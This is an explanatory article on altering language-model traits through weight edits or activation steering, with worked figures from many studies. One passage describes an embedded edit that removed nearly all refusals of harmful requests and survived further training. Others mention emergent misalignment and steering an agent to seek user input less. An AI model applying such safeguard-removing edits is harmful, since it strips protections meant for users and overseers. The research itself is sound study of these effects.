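# Changing an AI model's traits in its weights or in its activations: how long the change lasts, how far it spreads and what else it alters

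## Two places to change a trait, and three ways to judge the change

A large language model is a program that continues text. Chat assistants built on these models have recognisable habits, such as flattering users or inventing references. A trait here is a general tendency in a model's behaviour that shows across many prompts. Developers try to make models more honest or less sycophantic (less ready to tell users what they want to hear). Researchers sometimes make a model worse on purpose to study how bad traits arise.

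A trait can be changed in a model's weights, the stored numbers that define the model and stay fixed while it runs, or in its activations, the numbers it computes for each piece of each input. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new data, changes the weights. AI companies use it to set a model's default personality. Lambert (2026) calls this practice "character training" in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and Anthropic first applied it to its Claude 3 models. Activation steering leaves the weights alone and alters the activations during a run, usually by adding a fixed list of numbers at one point in the computation. Most published experiments on traits use open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion weights, far smaller than the leading commercial systems.

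### A prompt on its way through a model

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The software cuts the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron, which processes each position separately. Each part takes the current vectors as input and adds its output to them.

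Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added so far. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Whatever enters the stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it, so an addition at one layer can affect every later layer. After the last layer, the model converts the final position's vector into a probability for every possible next token, and here it produces "Austin".

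The weights determine what each layer would add for any input, and the activations are what the layers produce on a particular prompt. Lindsey and colleagues studied a prompt that mentions Dallas and leads the model to answer "Austin", and they found an intermediate pattern of activity that stood for Texas. When they suppressed it and switched on the pattern for California, which they had found by running the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, the model answered "Sacramento". The weights had not changed, so without the intervention the model would answer "Austin" again. This example is clearer than most, because their tracing method gives them a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they try.

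A developer could get the same wrong answer through the weights, by training the model on sentences that say Dallas is in California, and would then not have to intervene at run time. But the model might place Houston in California too, or the training might damage its arithmetic. Only tests would show whether either had happened. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares the weights to a landscape, which fine-tuning reshapes, and the activations to a path through it, which steering deflects.

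### LoRA adapters

Fine-tuning need not touch every weight. Many trait experiments train a LoRA adapter instead, a small change that sits beside the original weights. The name stands for low-rank adaptation, the subject of *LoRA* (2021). The method freezes each original weight matrix W and replaces it in the computation with

W′ = W + γBA,

where γ is a constant and B and A are two thin matrices, the only parts that training changes. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 1, B is a single column and A a single row, and together they hold 8,192. A rank-1 adapter for all the matrices of Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, comes to about 3 million numbers by the count in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*.

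How closely LoRA matches full fine-tuning depends on how much there is to learn. Thinking Machines found no difference on small and medium-sized datasets, and none in reinforcement learning (training from rewards) even at rank 1, but LoRA learned less efficiently once the data exceeded the adapter's capacity. In an earlier experiment on Llama-2-7B, cited in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), adapters of rank 16 and 64 performed worse than full fine-tuning. These comparisons measure how well a model learns a task. They don't show whether a trait trained with an adapter lasts as long, or has as few side effects, as an equally strong trait trained with full fine-tuning.

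Adapters also show that a weight change can be as temporary as an activation change. A developer can merge an adapter into the base weights, which adds no computation per run, as *BaLoRA* (2026) describes. The developer can instead keep the adapter in a separate file and serve the same base model with or without it, which makes the change as easy to withdraw as a steering vector.

### Three questions inside "weights or activations"

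The five main methods for changing a trait differ in where the change is located, how developers find it, and when they intervene. The contrast between weights and activations conflates these three differences.

Inference-time steering adds a steering vector to the residual stream while the model runs. The vector is a direction in activation space, typically the difference between the model's average activations with and without the trait. The steering coefficient sets how strongly the vector applies. Embedded steering makes a steering operation part of the weights, so there is no extra step at run time. Weight arithmetic adds task vectors to a model's weights or subtracts them. A task vector is a fine-tuned model's weights minus the weights it started from. Preventative steering adds the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards, so that fine-tuning builds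 less of the trait into the weights.

| Method | Where the change sits | How developers find it | When they intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference-time steering | In the activations; the vector is a separate file | Usually by contrasting examples | At run time, in every run |
| Embedded steering | In the weights | By contrasting examples | Once, after training |
| Weight arithmetic | In the weights | By training models and subtracting weights | Once, after training |
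| Fine-tuning | In the weights or a LoRA adapter | By training on examples | During training |
| Preventative steering | In the weights; the vector is gone by run time | By contrast for the vector, by training for the weights | During training |

The columns vary independently, but a study can change more than one at once. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compares prompting, steering and fine-tuning on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, with 1,000 test prompts for each. Its steering vectors came from contrasting prompts and its fine-tuned models from training, so any gap between steering and fine-tuning reflects both how the researchers found the change and where they put it.

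How a change is found can matter a great deal by itself. In *Persona Dosing*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to alter a model's activations at run time while the model's weights stayed frozen. On Llama-3.1-8B, it averaged 75.1 out of 100 on three traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination), against 41.9 for an ordinary vector from contrasting examples at the same layer. Both methods altered activations at run time, but the trained network can adjust its change to each input, which a fixed vector can't, so training may not account for the whole gap.

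### Scoring a trait

Scores like these come from a second language model that acts as a judge. The protocol in Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, is typical. The model under test answers 20 open questions that invite the trait, ten times each. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, receives each question and answer with a written description of the trait and returns a number from 0 to 100. The researchers score each answer by averaging the numbers the judge might have given, weighted by their probabilities. The trait score is the mean over all 200 answers.

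In one example, Jin and colleagues set a model to four average levels of sycophancy and asked it whether modern architecture lacks the charm of older styles. At level 20, the model began by calling the question nuanced. At 40 it praised the question, at 60 it agreed, and at 80 it began "Oh, absolutely!" The levels are averages over many questions, so a single answer can be well above or below the target.

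Strong steering can produce repetition or nonsense that still counts as malicious or flattering, so the judge gives a separate coherence score. Research groups define coherence differently, so the same score in two papers may not be comparable. Grant and colleagues ask whether a response is well formed and fits its context. The "coherency" score in *Steering at the Source* (2026) also requires an absence of hallucinations, which makes it awkward to use for a trait like hallucination. Jin and colleagues point out that their coherence score measures intelligibility, not truth or safety.

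We have some reason to trust the judges, because *Steering at the Source* reports agreement with human ratings, and Grant and colleagues checked their judge against a second judge model. The small number of questions seems a bigger worry. Jin and colleagues chose steering strengths that kept average coherence at 75 or above on ten questions, then tested those strengths on ten others. On Llama-3.1-8B, only one of three traits stayed above 75.

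### Persistence, generalization and side effects

Persistence is how well a trait change holds up against pressures such as a contrary prompt or a long conversation, during which the model may drift back. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, instructed Llama-3.3-70B to deflect questions about its own mistakes while steering it towards honesty. They ran the honesty test over 5 turns and a compassion test over 10, with a second copy of the model playing the user.

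The last is further training. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, measure what survives it with a simple ratio. Let R be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. Then

preservation = (R before the edit − R after further training) / (R before the edit − R just after the edit).

A preservation of 1 means the whole effect survived, and 0 means none did. Llama-3.1-8B refused 96% of harmful requests at the start and 1% after an embedded edit against refusal. Further training on example answers brought refusals back to 51%, which gives a preservation of (96 − 51) / (96 − 1), or 0.47. A separate run trained the edited model with reinforcement learning on a reward model's scores. Refusals stayed at 1%, a preservation of 1.00. The two runs used different data, so they don't show that reinforcement learning preserves the edit better than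 training on example answers does.

The example also shows why persistence can be a drawback. This edit removed a safeguard, and in the second run it survived training completely, even though the reward model gave harmful answers lower scores. A mistaken or malicious change lasts for the same reasons that a useful one does. With inference-time steering, the developer can undo the change by no longer adding the vector. Ostermann and colleagues list this reversibility as an advantage and note that ordinary fine-tuning is hard to undo. A developer who is unsure of a change therefore has some reason to prefer a less persistent method, at least at first.

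Generalization is how far a change reaches beyond the examples that produced it. The easiest test uses new prompts of the same kind, and a harder one uses a different domain. Herbster and colleagues derived an honesty direction from 50 scenarios in which a model had to admit a specific failure, then tried it on a standard honesty benchmark and in the deception game *Among Us*, where it also reduced dishonesty. Testing on a new model means, in practice, repeating the procedure, because a vector is specific to the activation space of the model it came from. The settings must change as well. To get an average sycophancy score of 40, Jin and colleagues had to set their strength parameter to 0.38 on Llama, 1.11 on Qwen and 0.30 on Gemma. Generalization can also be harmful. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples sometimes produces broad misbehaviour, which is called emergent misalignment.

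A side effect is a change in any behaviour or ability other than the target trait. Researchers usually look for side effects with general benchmarks. Herbster and colleagues used MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and two tests of chat quality. They also counted how often the steered model repeated its own sentences from earlier turns. Whether a change counts as generalization or a side effect depends on how the developer defines the target. If a model trained to stop flattering users also stops comforting them, the loss of warmth is a side effect, unless the developer regarded the comfort as flattery.

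### Comparing methods at equal strength

Almost any method has few side effects if it barely changes the trait. Suppose one method raises honesty by 40 points and lowers an exam score by 5, while another raises honesty by 10 and lowers the score by 1. A researcher can't tell from these figures which method has fewer side effects for the same gain in honesty, because the first might also lower the score by only 1 point if it were weakened to match the second. Using the same coefficient for both methods doesn't make them comparable, because the same coefficient can change behaviour by different amounts. In Jin and colleagues' work, the coefficient needed for a sycophancy of 60 fell from 1.49 to 0.87 after a second round of training on the same network.

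Researchers can fix this by tuning both methods to the same trait score and comparing their side effects, or by matching the side effects and comparing trait scores. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) does the second. It searches for the coefficient at which each method reaches a target coherence, then compares the trait scores at those coefficients.

Grant and colleagues matched two methods on a different side effect, the loss of a harmless trait. They compared preventative steering with inoculation prompting, which adds a request for the unwanted trait to the training prompts and removes it afterwards. Their training data consisted of malicious answers written entirely in capital letters. They reasoned that a selective defence should block the malice but not the harmless capitals. With no defence, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 99.4% of its text in capitals. They chose settings that reduced this to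 54.8% with inoculation prompting and 50.8% with preventative steering. At those settings, the "evil" scores were 31.5 and 37.5 respectively, compared with 91.9 for the undefended model. At stronger settings, each method blocked nearly all of the malice but also most of the capitals. Comparing strong inoculation with moderate steering would have shown a large advantage for inoculation that came only from the choice of settings.

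## Steering a trait by adding a direction to the activations

Inference-time steering requires a vector that points towards the trait and a rule for adding it to the activations. Much recent work finds the vector with a procedure that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025 for persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits such as malice or sycophancy. The procedure requires no training and uses at most a few hundred generated answers, which a second model judges.

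### From contrasting prompts to a vector

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes the full procedure. The procedure starts with a pair of opposite instructions, one that calls for the trait and one that calls for its absence. With a chat model, the instruction goes in the system prompt, the text that precedes a conversation. The paper also covers base models, which have had no chat training and don't reliably follow instructions, so for these it uses descriptions of a character instead. In one description, Alex agrees compulsively with whoever is speaking, and in the opposite one he changes his mind only when someone persuades him. The model then continues a sentence about, for instance, a friend who asks Alex whether his business idea is brilliant. Twenty such questions and five wordings of the instruction give 100 continuations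 for a trait.

Some continuations don't do what the prompt asked for, so a judge model scores each one for the trait and for coherence. The researchers discard any that fall below a threshold on either score. For the trait "evil" on OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published snapshots from throughout its training, 72% of the generated pairs passed the filter when the prompts described Alex's character, but only 14% passed when the model had to continue a dialogue.

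For each surviving continuation, the researchers record the residual stream at one layer and average it over the generated tokens. Let h̄⁺ be the mean of these averages with the trait and h̄⁻ the mean without it. The steering vector is

v = h̄⁺ − h̄⁻.

Averaging cancels random differences between the two groups, but not systematic ones. If the sycophantic answers also tend to be longer, v will point partly towards length.

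Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, tested how much skewed examples harm steering. They built vectors for ten concepts from examples of which about 90% came from a single cluster of topics. The resulting vectors pointed mostly toward the topic, with a cosine similarity to the topic direction of 0.85 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). The score on a steering benchmark fell from 0.565 to 0.306. The researchers' own method, which filters the vector to keep only directions along which the target concept varies more than other concepts do, scored 0.543 on the same skewed data.

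A trait also has more than one usable vector, and which one a researcher gets depends on the prompts used to extract it. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted three "evil" vectors from the same model, one each from character descriptions, dialogues and stories. Any two had a cosine similarity below 0.5. Yet when the researchers tried each vector on each kind of prompt, malice rose significantly in eight of the nine combinations.

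### Choosing the layer and the coefficient

The researcher then picks a layer and changes the residual stream there at every token:

h′ = h + αv.

Here h is the model's own activation and α is the steering coefficient. A positive α pushes the model towards the trait, and a negative α away from it. Some studies add the direction only at the generated tokens, and others also add it at the prompt tokens.

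Researchers usually steer at a layer in the middle of the network. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, used layer 22 of 46 in Gemma 2 27B and layer 32 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B. Herbster and colleagues tested different layers of the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B and found that honesty peaked around layer 26 and compassion at layer 29. With a fixed addition and a high coefficient, coherence in the compassion test collapsed beyond layer 30, just past the peak. Steering a smaller part of the network may preserve coherence better. In *Steering at the Source*, steering only the attention heads that produce a humorous style kept the text more coherent than steering the whole residual stream.

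The right coefficient varies between models partly because their activations differ in size: Kelkar and colleagues needed 2,000 on Gemma and 200 on Qwen for the same purpose. Moskvoretskii and colleagues get round this by writing the rule as

h′ = h + c · μ · v/‖v‖,

where ‖v‖ is the length of v and μ is the average length of the activations at that layer. Setting c to 0.1 then adds a vector one tenth as long as a typical activation, whatever the model.

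*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) tested 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B and found that the separation between the positive and negative examples did not predict how strongly the steered model showed the behaviour (a correlation of −0.045). With vectors from larger datasets, the coefficient could be set higher before the text broke down. Researchers find the coefficient by trial, and the careful ones tune it on one set of questions and report results on another.

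### Removing a direction instead of adding one

A variant of steering deletes the trait's direction from the activations. Let d be v scaled to length 1. The number dᵀh measures how much of h lies along d, and

h′ = h − d(dᵀh)

removes exactly that much.

Suppose the residual stream had only two dimensions, with the trait direction d, a unit vector, along the first, and two tokens had activations (3, 4) and (−1, 2). Adding −2d moves both by the same amount, to (1, 4) and (−3, 2). The first token still has some of the trait, and the second, which had none, is now further below zero. Projecting out d instead gives (0, 4) and (0, 2), so each token moves by a different amount and there is no coefficient to tune. But projection can only set the component to zero, so it can't strengthen a trait, and zero isn't necessarily the normal level. For example, ordinary, honest text may have a sizeable component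 along an honesty direction.

Herbster and colleagues set a token's component along d to a target value instead of zero, but only if the component falls below a threshold. The threshold is the boundary of a classifier they fit to separate honest from dishonest activations, and the target is a value typical of honest answers. (With a target of zero and no threshold, this is plain projection.) A related method reflects the token across the threshold, so the tokens furthest below it move the most. The effects of both methods depend on where ordinary text lies relative to the threshold. On Llama, neutral text such as exam questions fell near or below it, so the target method altered that text too and somewhat reduced the model's ability.

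### How long the change lasts

Steering ends when the software stops applying it, unless the developer has built the operation into the weights. Within the same conversation, though, earlier steering can still affect later replies. The model reads the steered replies as context, and the software normally reuses cached intermediate results for earlier tokens, including those computed under steering.

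The trait seems to last well while steering stays on. In Herbster and colleagues' multi-turn tests, honesty stayed, over all 5 turns, close to the level of a model prompted to be honest, and compassion held up over all 10. But adding a fixed vector produced the most repetition in both tests, and in the compassion test the text became less coherent as the conversation went on. The two threshold methods kept coherence steady and produced less repetition.

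Xenos and colleagues ran longer, 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B. They steered the model towards five topics, such as islands or pharmaceutical regulation, which are easier to detect than character traits. A judge marked whether each reply was on topic and whether it was fluent. The figures below compare the first three turns with the last three.

| Method | On topic | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
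| Mean-difference vector | 51% → 50% | 65% → 13% | 36% → 10% |
| Filtered vector | 95% → 98% | 98% → 83% | 93% → 80% |
| System prompt | 91% → 71% | 100% → 100% | 91% → 71% |
| No steering | 2% → 2% | 100% → 100% | 2% → 2% |

The plain vector steered the text towards the topic as strongly at the end as at the start, but by the end most of the text was repetitive. With the system prompt, the text stayed fluent but gradually drifted off topic. Only 36% of the early replies with the plain vector were both fluent and on topic. A better-made vector would therefore not necessarily become repetitive in the same way, and the filtered vector did not.

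*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) explains why the effect of steering can build up as the model generates text. Each steered token leaves an altered entry in the cache. The model reads those entries when it processes later tokens, and the vector is added to those tokens too, so a small change can compound into a large one. The paper proposes editing the cache once, after the model has processed the prompt, and making no further changes during the run.

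Steering can also weaken over a conversation. *DIAL* (2026) trains its steering on single replies, and over turns 2 to 10 its scores were 0.65 lower than for the same requests asked on their own. At turn 10 it scored 0.75, compared with 0.16 without steering. A version trained with earlier conversation turns included scored between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout.

No study seems to have switched steering off partway through a conversation and scored the replies that followed, but *VERS* (2026) offers indirect evidence. It steers reasoning models away from expressing doubt by adding a vector at about 36 paragraph breaks in an answer. Steering removed 99% of the doubt, and the effect did not fade towards the end of the answer. The same answers then went through the model twice, once with the edits and once without. Tokens directly after an edit changed a great deal. The edits could affect all other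 tokens, about 99% of the total, only through the cache, and those tokens changed very little. This suggests that the cache alone would not sustain a trait for long after steering stops, although these edits were sparse, and most trait steering edits every token.

The other experiment removes the vector partway through a single run. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) added a vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. The effect would have survived the subtraction if the layers in between had already produced a change that lasted without the vector. In all fourteen cases, on a Qwen and a Llama model, the effect disappeared unless the subtraction came at around layer 18 or later. The effect therefore depends on the vector staying in the activations through most of the computation. These were word tasks, and a trait might behave differently.

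Neither experiment addresses the effect of the model's earlier replies in the transcript. A model with ten of its own flattering replies in its context may well keep flattering, because it continues whatever text it is given. To rule this out, a developer would have to start a new conversation.

### Which traits respond

Bas and Novak tested steering on the 50 behaviours mentioned earlier, which range from writing in capitals to talking like Albert Einstein. For each behaviour, they contrasted the layer 15 activations from five positive and five negative prompts over 20 questions, and tried steering coefficients from 1 to 20.

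As the steering coefficient increased, trait expression rose, peaked at low to moderate values and then fell. Coherence and relevance to the question fell across the whole range, to nearly zero at the largest coefficients. The fall in the trait score is unsurprising, because text that has decayed into repetition expresses little of any trait. A minority of behaviours, mostly formatting habits, increased with stronger steering.

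Bas and Novak also compared steering with simply asking the same model to take on the behaviour. These are the average trait scores, out of 100:

| Category | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours, such as deception and sycophancy | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as pirates and vegans | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

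They conclude that steering can shift a disposition but can't supply knowledge. For example, a vector may change how the model talks without bringing up the facts of Marie Curie's life. This is plausible, but the data don't support it cleanly. Steered text averaged 49.3 for coherence, against about 88 for prompting, so many of the high trait scores came from partly incoherent text. In the coefficient sweep, character types and formatting habits peaked highest and personality traits peaked lower, which is hard to reconcile with the averages above. They also did all the steering at a single layer.

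Tests that hold text quality fixed give a better idea of what steering can achieve. Xenos and colleagues counted only settings at which fluency and relevance both stayed above 85. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average score for the "Big Five" personality traits was 66.9 without steering, 75.2 with either a mean-difference vector or a prompt, and 83.1 with their filtered vector. *Steer Like the LLM* fixed coherence at 80 and steered towards a set of persona traits. Mean-difference vectors scored 46.1 on Llama-3.2-3B, 49.8 on Llama-3.1-8B and 74.8 on Qwen2.5-7B. The best method, which learns to imitate the effect of a prompt, scored 91.8, 99.1 and 87.2 on the same three models. So when a mean-difference vector fails to change a trait, the problem may be the vector.

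Agents, which act through software tools, show a similar pattern. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) derived vectors for five traits from probes, small classifiers that detect a property from the activations. Without steering, 78% of the model's tool calls were requests for help from the user. Steering towards autonomy at a coefficient of 3 made it ask much less and act much more. Above 5, it stopped calling tools. Steering for persistence (not giving up) failed, and that trait also had the weakest probe.

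### Failures across models, and sycophancy under pushback

Steering that works on one model may have little effect on another. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a remark attributed to a Stanford professor. They steered the models toward acknowledging the hint in their written reasoning. On Gemma-3 12B, steering raised the acknowledgment rate by 26 percentage points on one question set, 10 on another and 6 on a third. The rate barely changed on any of the three sets for Gemma-3 4B, and it rose slightly on only one for Qwen-3.5 9B.

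The widest survey covers tasks and factual accuracy, not traits. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. Two of their three methods extract a vector from prompts that demonstrate a task, such as giving antonyms, and insert it into a run with no demonstrations. (One is called a "task vector", but it consists of activations, not weight differences.) Even with a search over every layer, many models showed no improvement and some got worse. The third method, DoLa, tries to make answers more factual by comparing the model's predictions at different layers. On one measure of truthfulness, it raised Llama 7B from 0.41 to 0.52, left Llama 3 8B at 0.49 and lowered Qwen 2 72B from 0.63 to 0.46. None of these methods adds a trait vector, so the failure rates don't carry over directly to trait steering.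 But the studies that introduced these methods had each tested only a handful of models, and most of the trait studies described here used three or fewer.

Sycophancy is a useful test of steering because it covers several behaviours. Kelkar and colleagues measured how often a model picks the answer that matches the user's stated opinion on a philosophical question. Steering with a vector built from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers lowered Gemma's agreement rate by 8.9 points, from 59.7%. Giving in to pushback on a factual question may respond differently to steering. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) asked trivia questions and then challenged the correct answers with lines such as "Are you sure?" Qwen2.5-1.5B switched to a wrong answer 41.8% of the time and Llama-3.2-1B 43.1%.

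The researchers then looked for a direction that separates cases where a model gives in from cases where it holds firm. They measured this separation as the chance that a randomly chosen case of giving in scores higher along the direction than a randomly chosen case of holding firm, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In a pilot on Qwen, a mean-difference direction scored 0.81, but only 0.53 on questions that had not been used to compute it. With the full data, the best results on unseen questions were 0.58 for Qwen and 0.55 for Llama, well below the 0.70 that the researchers had set in advance as the minimum for going on to intervene. The same procedure scored 1.00 in both models when used to detect whether a prompt contained any pushback.

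Because the direction fell short of the threshold, Aamir and Bin Adil never intervened on it. They found no usable direction at the position they examined, the last token before the reply, in two very small models. This doesn't show that steering against pushback fails. There is also some reason to doubt the threshold, since Nguyen and colleagues found, across four kinds of hint, no relationship between how well a probe could detect acknowledgment and how well steering could produce it. Still, the drop from 0.81 to 0.53 shows that a vector can look convincing on the examples that produced it and mean almost nothing on others.

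### Moving a vector to another model or another task

A vector taken from one model's activations can work surprisingly well on that model's close relatives. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona vectors from 17 snapshots of OLMo-3-7B during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text, and used them to steer the finished chat model. Vectors from 0.22% of the way through pretraining worked, even though their cosine similarity with the vectors from the end of pretraining was only about 0.3. Vectors from later snapshots had stronger effects, but the timing differed by trait. The "evil" vectors reached full strength after about 12 billion tokens of text, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

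This suggests that chat training uses existing directions rather than building new ones. However, the effects can be small even without any transfer. On the final base model, the "evil" vector raised the average malice score by about 11 points out of 100 on the same kind of prompt that produced it. The results were also only partly similar in a second model, Apertus-8B. Its early vectors for impoliteness and sycophancy mostly still steered the chat version, but "evil" vectors from before the 13-trillion-token mark, in a run of about 15 trillion, had almost no effect on it.

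Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, measured transfer in both directions, using vectors trained with rewards to improve mathematical reasoning. They expressed each result as a share of the gain that the receiving model gets from vectors trained on it directly. Vectors from a base model gave its instruction-tuned version 94% of that gain for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 74% for Llama-3.1-8B and 55% for Qwen2.5-7B. In the opposite direction, the shares were 38%, 28% and 36% respectively. Vectors from a mathematics-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B made the instruction-tuned version worse, at −34%. Reasoning gains aren't traits, but the imbalance matters for interpreting the OLMo result, because Moskvoretskii and colleagues moved their vectors only from earlier versions of a model to later ones.

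A vector from the original model can also work on a copy that has undergone some harmful fine-tuning. Herbster and colleagues tested a copy of Llama-3.3-70B that had been fine-tuned on risky financial advice, which lowered its score on an honesty benchmark from 56.3% to 46.2%. Adding the original model's honesty vector raised the score to 79.4% with the target method and 74.6% with the reflection method, both well above the original model's score. A developer could therefore extract a vector from a trusted version of a model and keep using it on later versions, at least while later training leaves that direction in place.

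The easiest kind of transfer seems to be applying a vector to new material within the same model. Nguyen and colleagues derived vectors from four kinds of hint and three question sets, then tested them across the different hints and question sets. The size of the effect depended on the material a vector was applied to, and hardly at all on the material it was derived from. On Qwen-3.5 9B, steering had no effect on two of the question sets, but vectors derived from those two still raised acknowledgment of hints on the third.

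Kelkar and colleagues reduced sycophancy using vectors for the roles of skeptic, judge and devil's advocate, which other researchers had extracted without reference to sycophancy. Measured by how strongly the model favoured the agreeing answer, these vectors achieved on average 68% of the reduction from a vector built to target sycophancy on Gemma, and 98% on Qwen. The Gemma result is more convincing because random vectors of the same size did almost nothing there. On Qwen, random vectors also reduced sycophancy, by amounts that varied widely, so part of the effect may come from disturbing the model in any direction. Steering towards two other roles, scientist and contrarian, reduced sycophancy on Gemma, whereas on Qwen steering away from them did. The sign of the coefficient can therefore differ between model families, so it needs checking on each new one.

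## Changing a trait by adding and subtracting weight differences

Weight arithmetic also treats a trait as a direction, but the direction runs through the weights. To find it, a developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on examples of the trait and records how far each weight moved:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_start.

Here θ is the list of all the model's weights, and τ is the task vector. (The first experiments mostly taught tasks such as reading digits, hence the name.) The developer then edits the original model:

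θ_new = θ_start + λτ.

The number λ sets the strength of the edit, as the steering coefficient does for steering.

Suppose a model has only three weights, (2, 5, 1), and fine-tuning on flattering answers changes them to (2.6, 5, 0.8). The task vector is then (0.6, 0, −0.2). Setting λ to 1 reproduces the fine-tuned model, and setting it to 0.5 gives (2.3, 5, 0.9), halfway between the original and fine-tuned models. Setting it to −1 gives (1.4, 5, 1.2). This moves each weight as far as fine-tuning did but in the opposite direction, so the model may flatter less than it did before fine-tuning.

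A second copy, fine-tuned on formal writing, might give the vector (0, −0.4, 0.1). Adding both vectors to the original model gives (2.6, 4.6, 0.9). The first weight changes as it did for flattery, and the second as it did for formality. The two changes to the third weight partly cancel, so its final value matches neither fine-tuned copy. Researchers call this interference.

The definition doesn't guarantee that behaviour will follow the arithmetic, so only experiments can show whether subtraction works. A network's output depends on its weights in a complicated way, so adding half of τ might produce no flattery at all, and adding −τ might produce nonsense.

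### The first experiments

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* and tried subtraction on toxic language. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early language model, on online comments with high toxicity scores, then subtracted the resulting vector from the original model. A classifier judged 1,000 texts from each version for toxicity. As a control, they measured each version's perplexity on Wikipedia articles. Lower perplexity means a model predicts the text better.

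| Version of GPT-2 Large | Toxic texts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Toxic vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Random vector of the same size added | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Trained to make toxic comments less likely | 0.0% | over 10¹⁰ |

The last version produced no toxic text only because the training had destroyed the model. The random vector had no effect, so the direction of the subtracted vector mattered and not just its size. Training a copy to be toxic and subtracting the resulting weight change did better on both measures than training the model on good examples.

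Subtraction also worked on image models. In the largest version of the image model CLIP tested, subtracting vectors for eight recognition tasks cut average accuracy on those tasks from 64.8% to 19.0%. Accuracy on ImageNet, a general image test used as the control, fell from 75.5% to 72.9%. A random vector lowered ImageNet accuracy by the same amount and barely affected the target tasks, so the small general loss may come from moving the weights that far in any direction.

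Ilharco and colleagues tested addition with the same eight image vectors. A model with two vectors added kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of two separate specialist models. With all eight added, the best model kept 91.2%. The training can be short, because a task vector reaches nearly its final direction early on, and combinations of two vectors stopped improving after a few hundred training steps.

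### From tasks to character traits

Toxicity is closer to a trait than digit reading is, but it is still mostly a property of the text. Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, applied the method to the "Big Five" personality traits. They fine-tuned ten copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 dialogues each, with one copy for the high end and one for the low end of each trait. They gave the edited models a 44-item personality questionnaire as an interview, and a GPT model scored the answers from 1 to 5.

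The researchers added each vector at 20 strengths, with λ from 0.1 to 2.0. Trait scores had a correlation above 0.9 with λ, and the traits kept strengthening beyond λ = 1, where the edited model is no longer between two trained models. The original model scored 4.24 for agreeableness, and the edited models scored from 1.1 to 4.9. Another method, which amplifies or suppresses selected neurons at run time, produced scores only from 3.0 to 4.2. Performance on a test of instruction following stayed stable throughout. This compares a weight change with an activation change on real character traits, but the weight vectors came from training, while the other method only searched for existing neurons, so the wider range may come from the training rather than from editing the weights.

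### Why the arithmetic can work

If a change to the weights is small enough, its effect on the output is close to linear. Let f(x, θ) be some output of the model on input x, such as its tendency to give a flattering answer. Then

f(x, θ_start + λτ) ≈ f(x, θ_start) + λ · τᵀ∇f(x),

where the gradient ∇f(x) lists how much the output changes per unit of change in each weight. The term τᵀ∇f(x) multiplies each weight's change by its influence and adds up the results. As long as the approximation holds, doubling λ doubles the effect and a negative λ reverses it. The effects of two vectors simply add.

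Linearity alone, however, doesn't stop an edit from damaging other abilities, as Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi (2025) point out in *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-Tuning*. Suppose fine-tuning on toxic text produces the vector (0.6, 0.2), and that toxicity depends only on the first weight and arithmetic skill only on the second, each with a gradient of 1. Subtracting the vector lowers toxicity by 0.6 but also lowers arithmetic skill by 0.2, even though both effects are perfectly linear. Tripling λ to remove more toxicity also triples the loss of arithmetic skill.

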